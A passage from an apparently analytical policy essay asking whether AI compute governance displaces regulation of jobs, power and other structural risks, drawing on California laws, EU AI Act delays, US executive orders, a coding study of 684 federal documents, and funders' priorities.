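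Industry opposition is a simpler explanation for the veto. Early in his veto message, Newsom noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California. Gizmodo's *California Governor Vetoes AI Bill Aimed at Preventing Catastrophic Harms* reported that he echoed the industry's complaint that the bill would harm innovation. A governor under pressure from those companies has good reason to say a bill covers too little, because that sounds better than saying it demands too much of them.

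Later events support this reading. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which Wiener had also written. It requires large developers of frontier models to publish their safety practices and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. Like SB 1047, it covers models based on their training compute, regardless of where people use them, so both of Newsom's objections apply to it. The main difference is that SB 53 requires less of companies. For example, they don't have to be able to shut a model down. If the neglect of high-risk uses had been decisive in 2024, Newsom would have had reason to veto SB 53 too.

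### California's other AI laws

Newsom also decided on many bills about particular uses of AI. The table sets the main ones beside his decisions on frontier models.

| Year | Frontier models | Uses of AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Vetoed SB 1047 | Signed more than a dozen laws on specific risks, including deepfakes of performers |
| 2025 | Signed SB 53 | Signed a law on companion chatbots (SB 243); vetoed a stricter bill on children's chatbots (AB 1064) and a bill on automated decisions at work |
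| 2026 | Signed a law on independent safety assessments of AI models | Signed limits on chatbots, protections against deepfakes and seven of nine AI bills that unions had backed; vetoed the other two, on health care |

The 2025 row looks most like displacement. About two weeks after signing SB 53, Newsom vetoed the first version of the No Robo Bosses Act, a bill on automated decisions at work that both chambers had passed with broad support. Unions lost several other AI bills that year. But the reported reason for the veto was unrelated to compute. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Newsom Sticks It to Trump, Signs ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*, the bill would have made employers warn workers in advance whenever an AI system could affect their working conditions, which Newsom thought too broad. California also kept making deployment rules that autumn. Besides the chatbot law, regulations applying the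 state's discrimination law to automated hiring took effect on 1 October 2025.

In 2026, state senator Jerry McNerney reintroduced his No Robo Bosses Act without the advance-notice requirement. He also removed its protections for gig workers after Uber and Lyft strongly opposed them. This is the best-documented trade in the Californian record, but McNerney didn't give up the protections to win a compute threshold, so it doesn't show that compute rules displaced deployment rules.

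Newsom signed the new version, SB 947, on 30 September 2026. From July 2027, employers in California may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or fire someone. If a system is primarily responsible for the decision, a person must review it and check it against other information, such as a manager's evaluation or the employee's work. The employer must give the worker written notice and the name of someone who can explain the decision. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, noted that no other US state had banned employers from relying on automated systems alone for such decisions.

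Other laws that Newsom signed that day limit workplace surveillance and keep clinical decisions with licensed health workers. Employers must also disclose when an AI system causes a mass layoff, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* (Lecher, 2026) reports that he signed laws to protect children online earlier that month, including one that limits chatbot sessions. Another September law requires chatbot operators to assess risks before they release a product, according to ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

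Union pressure probably explains much of the change from 2025. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that labour leaders had told Newsom his decisions on nine AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president. He signed seven of them. Earlier that month, he had travelled to South Carolina, the first state to vote in the 2028 Democratic primary. McNerney had also narrowed SB 947, which made it easier to accept.

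The legislature also considered frontier models in the same session. In June, *California lawmakers partner on pair of AI regulation bills* (Webster, 2026) described two bills on standards for independent assessments of AI systems. McNerney seems to have been one of the lawmakers behind them, in which case the same senator worked on model safety and automated firing in one year. By mid-September Newsom had signed legislation setting up a system for independent organisations to evaluate models, and he signed the workplace laws about two weeks later.

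Events also went against Newsom's forecast that compute rules would give people a false sense of security. If he had been right, demand for deployment rules should have fallen after he signed SB 53, but unions demanded more of them and won most of what they asked for. One year is a short test, and the unions' leverage over Newsom, a likely presidential candidate, could have hidden a small drop in demand, but nothing in these events suggests a large one.

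The workplace laws deal with only part of the structural problem. SB 947 stops an employer from letting software decide whom to fire, but it doesn't stop the employer from firing a whole department because software can do the work. The new rules require employers to disclose that second kind of decision. The theory of gradual disempowerment is mainly about such decisions, and its proposed remedies, such as taxing the revenue AI generates, would cost businesses much more than a human review. California's record is therefore good evidence that compute rules and modest deployment rules can advance together. It is weaker evidence about costly institutional remedies, because the package didn't include any.

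### The European timetable

The EU is the clearest case of deployment rules stalling while compute rules went ahead. The AI Act's deployment rules cover high-risk uses such as hiring, credit and education, while its rules for general-purpose models depend partly on training compute. Legislators gave the two sets of rules different starting dates, and in 2026 they moved some of those dates.

| Rules | Original start | Start after the 2026 amendments | Delay |
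|---|---|---|---|
| Duties of general-purpose model providers | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged | None |
| Commission's power to fine those providers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged | None |
| High-risk uses, stand-alone systems | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 | 16 months |
| High-risk AI built into products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 | 12 months |

Under the original timetable, the duties on stand-alone high-risk systems would have started a year after those on general-purpose models. The gap is now two years and four months because of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments to the Act. The Commission proposed it on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider effort to simplify digital law, according to White & Case's *EU agrees Digital Omnibus deal to simplify AI rules*. Negotiators for the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026.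 The Council announced its final approval on 29 June, according to Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reported the amendments in force on 29 July, four days before the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun.

PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* says the delay was meant to ensure that the necessary standards and support measures were in place first. A technical standard sets out, for instance, how a company can show that its hiring software is accurate enough. Without one, the company has a legal duty but no agreed way to meet it, so it can't be confident that it complies.

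This explains fairly well why general-purpose models were treated differently. Their developers already had the Code of Practice, while European standards bodies, in which industry experts play a large part, were still writing the standards for high-risk uses. Those standards have to work for banks, hospitals, schools and employers, and for systems that do quite different jobs. Moving the people who wrote the Code off general-purpose models would not have produced those standards.

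Compute rules could plausibly have displaced deployment rules in one way, by taking up staff time at the Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models. Companies also needed guidance from the Commission on the high-risk rules. If the office's staff put off that guidance because they were busy with the Code, compute rules did delay deployment rules somewhat. Staff records or interviews could show whether that happened. The omnibus also expanded the office's enforcement role, so any competition for its staff could get worse. But even if the guidance had been prompt, companies would still have been waiting for the technical standards.

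Deregulation is the other main explanation. The Council presented the package as part of its simplification agenda for digital rules, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. Companies had also lobbied for a delay. In July 2025 the heads of dozens of European businesses asked for a two-year pause on the rules for both high-risk systems and general-purpose models. The EU refused to postpone the model rules but later postponed the high-risk ones, so lobbying alone doesn't explain why only those were delayed. Readiness probably made the difference, since a delay is much easier to grant when officials admit that the standards are missing.

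The number of affected companies may have mattered too. The Code's safety chapter was written with only a few developers in mind, many of them American. The high-risk rules affect companies and public bodies across the EU, which can complain to their own governments. Deployment rules would face this broader opposition even if the Act had no training-compute threshold. Colorado's delay shows that deployment rules can be delayed without such a threshold.

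The same amendments added deployment rules banning "nudifier" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, and the use of AI to create child sexual abuse material. They also gave companies more freedom to process personal data for detecting bias. Negotiators could evidently agree on new limits on use while the model rules were starting to have an effect. They acted quickly against a visible abuse that few companies would defend, but were slow to regulate everyday decisions about jobs and credit.

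The delay still increases structural risk, whatever caused it. The high-risk rules require human oversight of the systems they cover. For another 16 months, an employer can build its hiring around an AI system without meeting that requirement, and by December 2027 it may have fewer people who know how to do the work themselves. The rules would have kept some people involved in important decisions, though employers could still have replaced staff.

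### What became of the 2023 US executive order

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 covered compute, workers and civil rights, so the officials drafting it didn't have to choose among them. It required companies to report very large training runs and computing clusters. It told the Department of Labor to write principles for employers on using AI and asked the president's economic advisers to study AI's effects on work. It also told agencies to address discrimination by automated systems in areas such as hiring, housing and public benefits.

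They did give compute stronger legal backing. The reporting requirement bound companies, whereas the sections on workers mostly produced studies and voluntary guidance. The limits of the president's powers explain this difference better than a preference for compute does. A law on defence production already allowed him to demand information from industry, but he had no comparable power to give private employees new rights against their employers, which would normally take an act of Congress.

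President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) records. The parts fared as follows:

- Compute reporting lost its basis. The Commerce Department had proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports regular, but it never finished the rule.
- The instructions on workers lapsed. Because the resulting guidance was voluntary, employers had no legal duty to shed.
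- The instructions on civil rights lapsed too, though the older laws against discrimination still apply to employers and landlords who use AI.

No federal protections for workers replaced the order, but an administration that was deregulating in general was unlikely to offer any. A better test of crowding out would be a government that dropped compute reporting but still wanted to regulate workplaces.

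Chip export controls survived because they rested on different legal authority, but they weren't safe from deregulation either. The Trump administration withdrew a broader rule on chip exports that President Biden had issued in his last days in office. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes a promised replacement whose form and timing were still unclear. Counting the reversals of 2026, trade and security officials changed chip policy several times in two years, while labour policy on AI hardly changed. But the changes in chip policy followed arguments about China and sales, and none appears to have depended on dropping a protection for workers.

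### Early access to frontier models

Federal oversight of frontier models returned in a different form in 2026. In April, Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had advanced hacking abilities. On 2 June, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which asks developers to let the government examine new models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access. Officials use a classified test of cyber capability, rather than training compute, to decide which models the order covers.

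The Congressional Research Service lists nine tasks the order gives federal agencies. They include securing government networks, setting up a centre to share information about software flaws, and prosecuting cybercrime. None concerns AI's effects on workers or civil rights. The Service describes a shift from AI safety, such as making systems follow human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

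After a pause of about 17 months, the federal government rebuilt part of its oversight of frontier models and did nothing similar for workers. This is the strongest evidence in the federal record for the critics' broader complaint. The government reacted to a sudden, visible danger, much as Sahoo's theory of policy myopia would predict. But the evidence supports a claim about frontier security, and only indirectly one about compute, because a government unaware of training-compute thresholds could have reacted to Mythos in the same way.

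The framework is officially voluntary, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that it works like a licence. On 12 June the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access to them. Two weeks later OpenAI limited GPT-5.6's release to a small group at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In early August the administration reportedly completed the framework but declined to publish it.

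In October, Adam Conner pointed out in the legal publication Lawfare that outsiders still didn't know which models it covered or who had access to it (*The Many Open Questions*, 2026). Conner also wrote the article for the Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, so the two pieces reflect one observer's judgement. The June events still show that the government is willing to interfere with a company's products when it sees a threat to national security. The Brennan Center (2026) saw the order as an attempt to reconcile that concern with a general dislike of regulation.

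An employer's decision to replace staff would not trigger a test of cyber capability. The framework would also miss many models the employer might choose. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework leaves out open models, which companies can download and run themselves.

The unpublished framework also creates a structural problem by giving the executive branch power over private companies without public rules. Conner's think tank warned that a president could favour a company in which his family had invested, or give his own party early access to a model. It asked for judicial review, mandatory disclosure and a way for Congress to overrule the president. An effort to control frontier models created the need for these institutional remedies, so frontier oversight can add to the work on structural risk as well as compete with it.

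### Federal action against state AI laws

In December 2025, Trump signed an order telling his administration to sue states that regulate AI and to withhold funds from them. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, wrote that the order served industry lobbyists and undermined years of work by consumers and advocates. States had written most US rules on chatbots, deepfakes and automated decisions, so the order threatened deployment rules more than any compute policy did.

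The December order also threatened compute rules. A lawsuit could target SB 53, which has a training-compute threshold, just as it could target a state law on automated hiring. We would expect this if deregulation were the cause. If compute rules had displaced deployment rules, the administration would have sacrificed deployment rules to protect or extend compute rules. *AI Security Order Acknowledges Risks, But Stops Short of Regulating Industry* contrasts the December order, which sought a "minimally burdensome" national framework, with the greater interest in oversight six months later. Even then, the administration made its exception for security threats and kept the industry provisions formally voluntary.

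Federal inaction may even have encouraged deployment rules in California, since politicians at one level of government can win votes by filling a gap left by another. On 29 September 2026, Trump announced that technology executives had signed a voluntary safety agreement, which he called "morally binding". When Newsom signed the worker protections the next day, he said that California had to do much more "in the absence of federal leadership". As a Democrat, he had an interest in drawing that contrast, but the timing is consistent with his remark.

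A future federal law could still provide the direct evidence of displacement that is missing so far. The Congressional Research Service mentions a draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, that would set out security testing for frontier models, and a proposed Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act. Congress could pass both. But negotiators could also cancel state laws on automated firing in exchange for a single national rule on frontier models, which would take protections away from workers. If that rule used a training-compute threshold, and the negotiators wouldn't have cancelled the state laws anyway, critics of compute governance would have the evidence they need.

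### AI in the 2026 midterms

Voters gave Congress a strong reason to consider more than chips. The law firm WilmerHale's advice to companies, *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), calls AI a newly prominent issue in the November elections. Candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that people blamed on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Democrats won both houses and will control the committees from January 2027.

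None of these campaign issues is a complaint about large training runs. Job loss is a standard example of structural risk, and data centres link compute to household bills in a way that export controls don't. Years of argument about thresholds and chips evidently did not keep jobs off the political agenda. The elections are consistent with the October 2025 message test, in which jobs scored highest.

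WilmerHale expects the new congressional majorities to use their oversight powers to examine export controls, military uses of AI and cybersecurity. It predicts they will look closely at how the Commerce Department approved chip sales to China and how the department stops buyers from reselling chips. It also expects them to question developers about safety testing and bias. Jobs are the first campaign concern it lists but aren't among its main predictions for oversight, though it also expects a sharp rise in state and federal legislation.

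*Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) collects lawmakers' statements about investigations they planned and sorts the plans under ten headings. These include "Nvidia and chips" and "Data centers", but none is named for jobs or labour. On 23 November, after Nvidia had reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive, Hakeem Jeffries, the Democrats' choice for Speaker of the House, promised a "swift, thorough and wide-ranging investigation" of the company and the Commerce Department. Export-control legislation was also under discussion as part of the annual defence bill.

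Candidates talked about jobs, but within three weeks of the election Jeffries was promising to investigate Nvidia. The committees' time is limited, and a long investigation would use some of it. This may be a case of displacement among officials, which surveys of the public can't detect.

A more ordinary explanation is that Congress investigates officials and companies that may have broken rules, and can subpoena their documents. That process suits a suspected abuse of export licences but not the gradual loss of office jobs, which may involve no wrongdoing and would be remedied through legislation. More investigations will therefore concern chips than jobs, even if lawmakers care more about jobs. Much of the anger at the Commerce Department was also about corruption and ties between business and government, which are themselves structural problems.

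Industry money could limit what Congress passes next. ABC News' *The AI industry is all in for the 2026 midterms* (2026) reported in April that millions of dollars linked to AI were going into the campaigns, and that groups partly funded by industry leaders disagreed about how the government should oversee the technology. If labour bills fail in the new Congress, lobbying records and committee votes would help show whether companies defeated them or lawmakers ran out of time after working on chips. Trump could also veto any that pass.

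Some supporters of frontier regulation don't regard it as a substitute for labour policy. In one article, the Center for American Progress called for new rules on frontier models and for Congress to address fears of job displacement. It warned that public distrust "will not be solved by frontier AI governance alone".

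## Which risks AI policy documents cover

Finding out how often governments consider each kind of risk takes a count of many documents, since the history of a single law can't show it. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) provides such a count for the US federal government, covering 684 documents and using data from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Its figures support the claim that governments neglect structural risk, but not the claim that federal policy concentrates on AI takeover instead, because takeover gets about as little attention as inequality.

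### How the MIT study works

The documents come from AGORA, an archive of AI laws, regulations and standards at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Hung and colleagues selected federal documents whose last major activity, such as proposal or enactment, was between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA*, an AGORA document can be a whole law or just one section about AI within a longer law. One long act can therefore account for many documents.

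The study uses a list of 24 risks that MIT researchers drew up from 74 earlier frameworks. Each document gets one of three scores for each risk:

- 1 if it doesn't mention the risk;
- 2 if it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences, without specific measures against it;
- 3 if it sets out measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

To score above 1, a document has to discuss the risk itself. A law that creates an oversight board, for example, doesn't cover "governance failure" unless it describes how oversight might fail.

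Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, assigned the scores. The project's researchers chose it after comparing five models with six human reviewers on six documents, according to CSET's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*. That is a small test for a job of this size, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* describes a systematic validation as still under way.

The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, warns that the model tends to count a risk as covered when a document merely uses the language of governance. Its *AI Governance Map* rejects its own finding that governance failure is among the most covered risks, because the model misapplies that category. If the model generally overcounts, the risks it rarely found are probably rarely covered, though its errors may differ from risk to risk.

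### What the 684 documents cover

The table shows ten of the 24 risks. "Detailed" means a score of 3, and "mentions" includes both brief and detailed coverage.

| Risk | Mentions | Share of 684 | Detailed | Share of 684 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security of AI systems | 332 | 48.5% | 73 | 10.7% |
| Competitive dynamics | 251 | 36.7% | 41 | 6.0% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 123 | 18.0% | 40 | 5.8% |
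| Cyberattacks and weapons | 112 | 16.4% | 48 | 7.0% |
| Discrimination | 87 | 12.7% | 37 | 5.4% |
| Loss of human agency | 64 | 9.4% | 16 | 2.3% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 38 | 5.6% | 10 | 1.5% |
| Inequality and job quality | 36 | 5.3% | 7 | 1.0% |
| Power centralisation | 21 | 3.1% | 1 | 0.1% |
| Devaluation of human effort | 16 | 2.3% | 0 | 0% |

The risks in the last three rows matter most to critics who worry about work and power. At most eight of the 684 documents, a little over 1%, discuss any of these three risks in detail. The documents span six years that included the arrival of ChatGPT and a national argument about jobs.

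AI pursuing its own goals, the risk behind most stories of AI takeover, appears in 38 documents, compared with 36 for inequality and job quality. The most covered risk is the security of AI systems, which concerns flaws that let someone break into a system or manipulate it. Several risks outside the table also appear far more often than AI pursuing its own goals, including unreliable performance (261 documents), loss of privacy (184) and fraud (160). Regulators are familiar with these concerns, most of which are unrelated to human extinction.

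Critics have a better case if they include catastrophic misuse. The category for dangerous capabilities and the one for cyberattacks and weapons each appear in more than three times as many documents as the one for inequality and job quality, and in more than five times as many if only detailed treatment counts. The gap may be wider, because Hung and colleagues' appendix prints the definitions of fraud and of cyberattacks and weapons under each other's headings. This is probably an error in the text, but if the language model used the swapped definitions, the correct figures for cyberattacks and weapons would be 160 mentions and 62 detailed treatments.

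Some structural risks get attention. "Competitive dynamics" means a race between developers or states that leads them to release unsafe systems, which is very close to what Zwetsloot and Dafoe meant by structure. It comes second in the table, though only 16% of the documents that mention it go into detail, compared with 43% for discrimination. A careless coder might also apply this label to a bill that urges the United States to outpace China, even if its sponsors see the race as a reason to speed up.

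Of the 24 risks, loss of human agency is the closest to gradual disempowerment, because it includes people handing key decisions to AI systems. It is covered in 64 documents, more than cover AI pursuing its own goals. The most neglected questions are therefore those about who gains and who loses from AI.

### Experts' priorities as a benchmark

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) provides a benchmark for these counts. It surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries on the same 24 risks between September and November 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously over several rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's responses and reasons.

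For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. A catastrophe could be more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to something like democracy. They did this twice, once assuming that governments and organisations would take no further measures specific to AI, and once assuming they would take practical, cost-effective ones. The table shows four of the five risks the experts rated most severe alongside the federal counts.

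| Risk | Average severity, 1 to 5 | Chance of catastrophe, no new measures | Chance of catastrophe, practical measures | Federal documents mentioning it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 123 |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 112 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 251 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 21 |

The experts considered power centralisation about as severe as dangerous capabilities, but nearly six times as many federal documents mention dangerous capabilities as mention power centralisation. When Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to name their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to cyberattacks and weapons at 26.8%. The experts also estimated an 11% chance of catastrophe from inequality and unemployment if practical measures are taken. On this evidence, federal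 documents give the distribution of power and income much less attention than the experts think it warrants.

The survey is an imperfect benchmark. Some participants nominated themselves, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may worry about it more than their colleagues do. The participants specialized in AI risk but had no record of accurate forecasting. A $100 billion loss is also a fairly low threshold for a change that affects a whole economy. However, Saeri and colleagues suspect that the scale suits sudden security disasters better than gradual social change, which would make structural risks look less severe than the experts believed. The experts answered in late 2025, but some of the documents date from 2020, when AI systems could do much less.

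Saeri and colleagues didn't ask which risks governments could reduce. A legislature could reasonably spend more time on a slightly smaller danger if it knew how to reduce it. The experts' comments suggest that power centralisation is hard to reduce, because whoever controls AI gains money and influence that help them keep control. They mentioned economies of scale in compute as one cause. Saeri and colleagues concluded that this kind of problem is a matter for competition policy, labour protection and the design of institutions, and that safeguards built into a model can't solve it.

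Hung and colleagues used the survey differently, to compare industries. The experts had rated each industry's vulnerability to each risk from 1 to 5. Hung and colleagues converted that rating, v, to a scale from 0 to 1 and subtracted m, the share of documents on the risk that mention the industry:

Divergence = (v − 1)/4 − m

Finance got the highest rating, 5, for vulnerability to fraud, but only 20% of the documents on fraud mention finance, so the divergence is 1 − 0.20 = 0.80. Across all 24 risks, finance had the largest divergence of the 14 industries in the study. Banks and insurers must also obey a large body of general regulation, most of which AGORA leaves out because it isn't specifically about AI, so the large divergence doesn't mean that finance is unregulated.

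### What the counts leave out

A count of AI documents also omits laws that affect structural risk. Competition law, unemployment insurance and the tax code all influence who gains from AI, whether or not they mention it. The count could therefore overstate how neglected structural risk is, though we can't tell from it by how much.

The counts also combine proposals with laws in force, so a bill that nobody voted on counts as much as a statute. A section on research fellowships in a flood-forecasting bill counts as much as a major executive order. For enacted laws alone, the best evidence comes from the two articles in the Emerging Technology Observatory's series, which cover 147 documents from January 2020 to March 2025. Of these, 111 came from the annual acts that authorise defence spending. In the second article's analysis, security was the most common risk-related subject, followed by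 reliability and safety. Most of the enacted documents ordered studies, funded research or brought people together, and very few placed concrete requirements on AI systems. Even those on security have mostly produced reports and programmes.

Congress's reliance on defence acts could explain much of the pattern. Congress passes one every year, so members who want to enact something about AI have good reason to attach it to that act. A study of hacked military software fits easily into a defence act, but a tax on automation doesn't. Job quality would rarely come up in such a collection even if nobody in Washington had proposed a training-compute threshold.

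These figures don't measure whether compute governance crowds out other work. The 24 categories are kinds of risk, and compute governance is a tool that governments can use against several of them. A chip export rule might count under the category for cyberattacks and weapons, the one for competitive dynamics, or both. The table therefore has no separate figure for work on compute governance. It also combines six years of data, so it can't show whether coverage of jobs fell after the first chip controls in October 2022.

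The underlying data could support a better test. MIT's interactive charts let users pick out documents that mention a compute threshold, so a researcher could check whether those documents cover jobs and power less than similar documents without one. The threshold itself might not explain a difference, since people who write threshold bills are probably already more interested in frontier models. Comparing the same committee's bills before and after it started working on compute would be more informative.

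The MIT AI Risk Initiative also found that, across the roughly 1,000 mostly American documents in the full archive, risks come up most often in connection with deploying and operating AI systems. This counts against the critics, because if controls on development had taken over AI policy, we would expect more emphasis on the earlier stages. The same analysis found that societal risks and risks specific to frontier AI were both under-represented.

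The balance may have changed since the study's cut-off in January 2026. Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes two new bills on frontier models, one to create a testing framework and one to require developers to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. Senator Mark Warner, who introduced the testing bill, also sponsored a 2026 bill to help companies share data on AI and their workforces with the Department of Labor, according to the American Action Forum, a think tank that tracks AI legislation.

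### State committees and the question of jobs

State governments are a useful comparison because they don't write defence acts. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) used an earlier version of the same list of risks to hand-code the reports of all 18 state AI committees that had published one. The table compares their results with the federal ones.

| Risk | Federal documents mentioning it | State committee reports mentioning it |
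|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | 13% | 61% |
| Inequality and job quality | 5% | 44% |
| Power centralisation | 3% | 16% |
| Cyberattacks and weapons | 16% | 16% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 18% | 11% |
| Loss of human agency | 9% | 5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 37% | 5% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | 6% | 0% |

A committee report is a general survey of AI, so it will naturally mention more risks than one section of a federal bill. With only 18 reports, 5% means a single state. The order of the risks is more informative than the percentages. Jobs and inequality rank near the bottom of the federal list but close to the top in the states, where 11 of the 18 committees had economic growth among their purposes and several wanted to prepare workers for AI. A body's purpose seems to strongly affect which risks it writes about.

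Power centralisation scores low in both columns. Migineishvili and colleagues point out that companies were well represented in the committees' work, while labour and community groups were not. Of the 35 outside participants in New Jersey's report, 19 came from industry and three from civic groups. Executives who hope to sell AI to a state have little reason to warn it about their own influence. The committees also discussed benefits in more depth than risks and tended to treat the spread of AI as inevitable, so few considered whether a state might refuse it.

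### Companies and their own power

Company documents suggest a similar motive. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, found none that acknowledged power centralisation, though some acknowledged job losses. JPMorgan Chase told its investors that AI could displace workers, and IBM wrote that AI agents might automate many roles.

In 2026 a single analyst scored 21 governance instruments on how they address 29 risks, to compare company policies with public ones. The instruments included the EU AI Act, international declarations and AI developers' safety frameworks. An instrument scored 0 if it didn't address a risk, 1 if it mentioned it, 2 if it contained some provisions against it, and 3 if it also provided for enforcement. The average score was 0.64, below the score for mentioning a risk.

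Alignment and control had the highest average score of the eight risk groups, at 1.04. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy scored 2.3 on alignment and control but 0.3 on economic and systemic risks. Google DeepMind's framework also scored 2.3 on alignment but zero on economic risks. The EU AI Act, which is binding, scored only 1.3 on alignment.

One person did all the scoring, so we can't tell how often a second reader would have disagreed, although the analyst published the reasons for each score. The analyst also chose the instruments partly for their relevance to frontier AI, which makes a focus on alignment more likely. Even so, AI pursuing its own goals is a central subject in developers' frameworks but rare in the federal documents. Someone who mainly reads what AI companies publish could easily and wrongly conclude that alignment dominates AI policy as a whole.

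Developers can test a model for dangerous behaviour without anyone's permission, but addressing job losses requires reforms outside their control. They are also unlikely to set binding limits on their own market share. They would therefore have reason to focus their policies on dangerous model behaviour even if no government had ever regulated compute.

Security was prominent in companies' policies before the MIT project began. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) compared 13 sets of rules that AI companies wrote for their users. More than ten covered attacks on the confidentiality, integrity or availability of computer systems, while only six covered the unsafe use of AI in autonomous systems. People coded these rules by hand, so the emphasis on security in AI policy does not come only from Claude's reading of the documents.

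### African governments and the race to catch up

If compute governance were the main cause of neglect, governments that focus little on it should say more about structural risk. African governments are a reasonable test, because a government with no large training runs to supervise has little reason to build its AI policy around them. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) describes Africa as mostly using frontier AI made elsewhere and producing less than 0.5% of the world's machine-learning and large language models.

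Iluobe and Selvan read 35 speeches, press releases and statements from 2023 to 2026, along with AI strategies from thirteen countries and the African Union. Every strategy strongly emphasized economic development, and six of the thirteen countries' strategies gave safety a low priority. The risks governments discussed were mostly disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and disruption to jobs. They paid little attention to the concentration of power, the erosion of democracy or dependence on foreign technology, though Kenya's strategy raised the power of technology platforms.

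Iluobe and Selvan call the neglected risks "structural", but they define the term differently from most critics of compute governance. They class job losses as a near-term risk and misaligned AI as a structural one, so job losses are a partial exception to the neglect they describe. The policy documents omit both power centralisation, which Washington's also omit, and the danger that advanced AI will pursue its own goals.

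Iluobe and Selvan explain this mainly by what they call the catch-up imperative. Governments short of money for health, schools and electricity hope AI will help their economies grow, and once they see it mainly as an opportunity, caution looks like an obstacle. Iluobe and Selvan don't think poverty is the whole explanation, since some of the harms have already arrived. They also cite research showing that large technology companies influence which issues governments treat as priorities.

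This comparison shows that a government can neglect the concentration of power without being preoccupied with compute. It is weaker evidence about the United States, where the same gap could have a different cause. Iluobe and Selvan didn't code the documents for compute policy, so they might have missed some interest in it. African officials also follow an international debate that richer countries lead, so London's or Washington's focus on frontier models could have influenced what they left out.

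### Why regulators find structural risk hard to write about

Iluobe and Selvan offer another explanation, which applies equally to rich countries. A deepfake or a data leak has an identifiable victim and often breaks an existing kind of rule. Concentration of power harms people indirectly and over a long period, and it is harder to say who should fix it. Hung and colleagues make a similar point about the federal documents, where privacy and security fit established legal categories and tend to get more operational detail.

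An existing branch of law evidently isn't enough to get a risk covered in detail. The United States has had civil rights laws for decades, and 37 of the 87 federal documents that mention discrimination treat it in detail. But competition law is older still, and only one of the 21 documents that mention power centralisation goes into detail.

Political disagreement may account for more of the difference. Hung and colleagues observe that inequality, power centralisation and similar risks raise questions about fairness and distribution that the affected groups struggle to agree on. Almost everyone wants AI systems to be harder to hack, but a measure that moves income from the owners of AI to the workers it replaces would hurt the owners, who can afford to lobby against it. A bill's sponsor may find it easier to mention inequality in a preamble than to propose a remedy. That would fit the federal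 figures, in which 29 of the 36 documents on inequality and job quality mention it only briefly.

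## How funders and governments divide money and staff

Budgets are better evidence of priorities than documents, because a legislator can mention inequality in a bill without funding any work on it. Public records suggest that private donors to AI safety spend heavily on technical research and give a small part of their money to compute governance. Research on gradual disempowerment depends on the same donors, while work on labour and civil rights mostly has different ones.

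Funders tend to put compute governance, structural risk and "other frontier safety" under one heading. The last covers everything else meant to stop advanced models from causing a catastrophe, such as alignment research, tests for dangerous abilities and courses for new safety researchers.

### What the largest funders support

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) is the fullest public survey of who pays for AI safety. Manifund runs a website where donors fund public project proposals. The table shows the six largest of the 13 funders the bulletin listed on 1 November.

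| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Stated interests in AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion | Catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | none | $250 million | Biological and cyber resilience, model safety, young people |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million | Frontier AI, digital minds |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Misuse, AI welfare, cooperation between AI systems |
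| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100 million | Safety and governance capacity in Asia and Europe |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million | Mostly existential risk |

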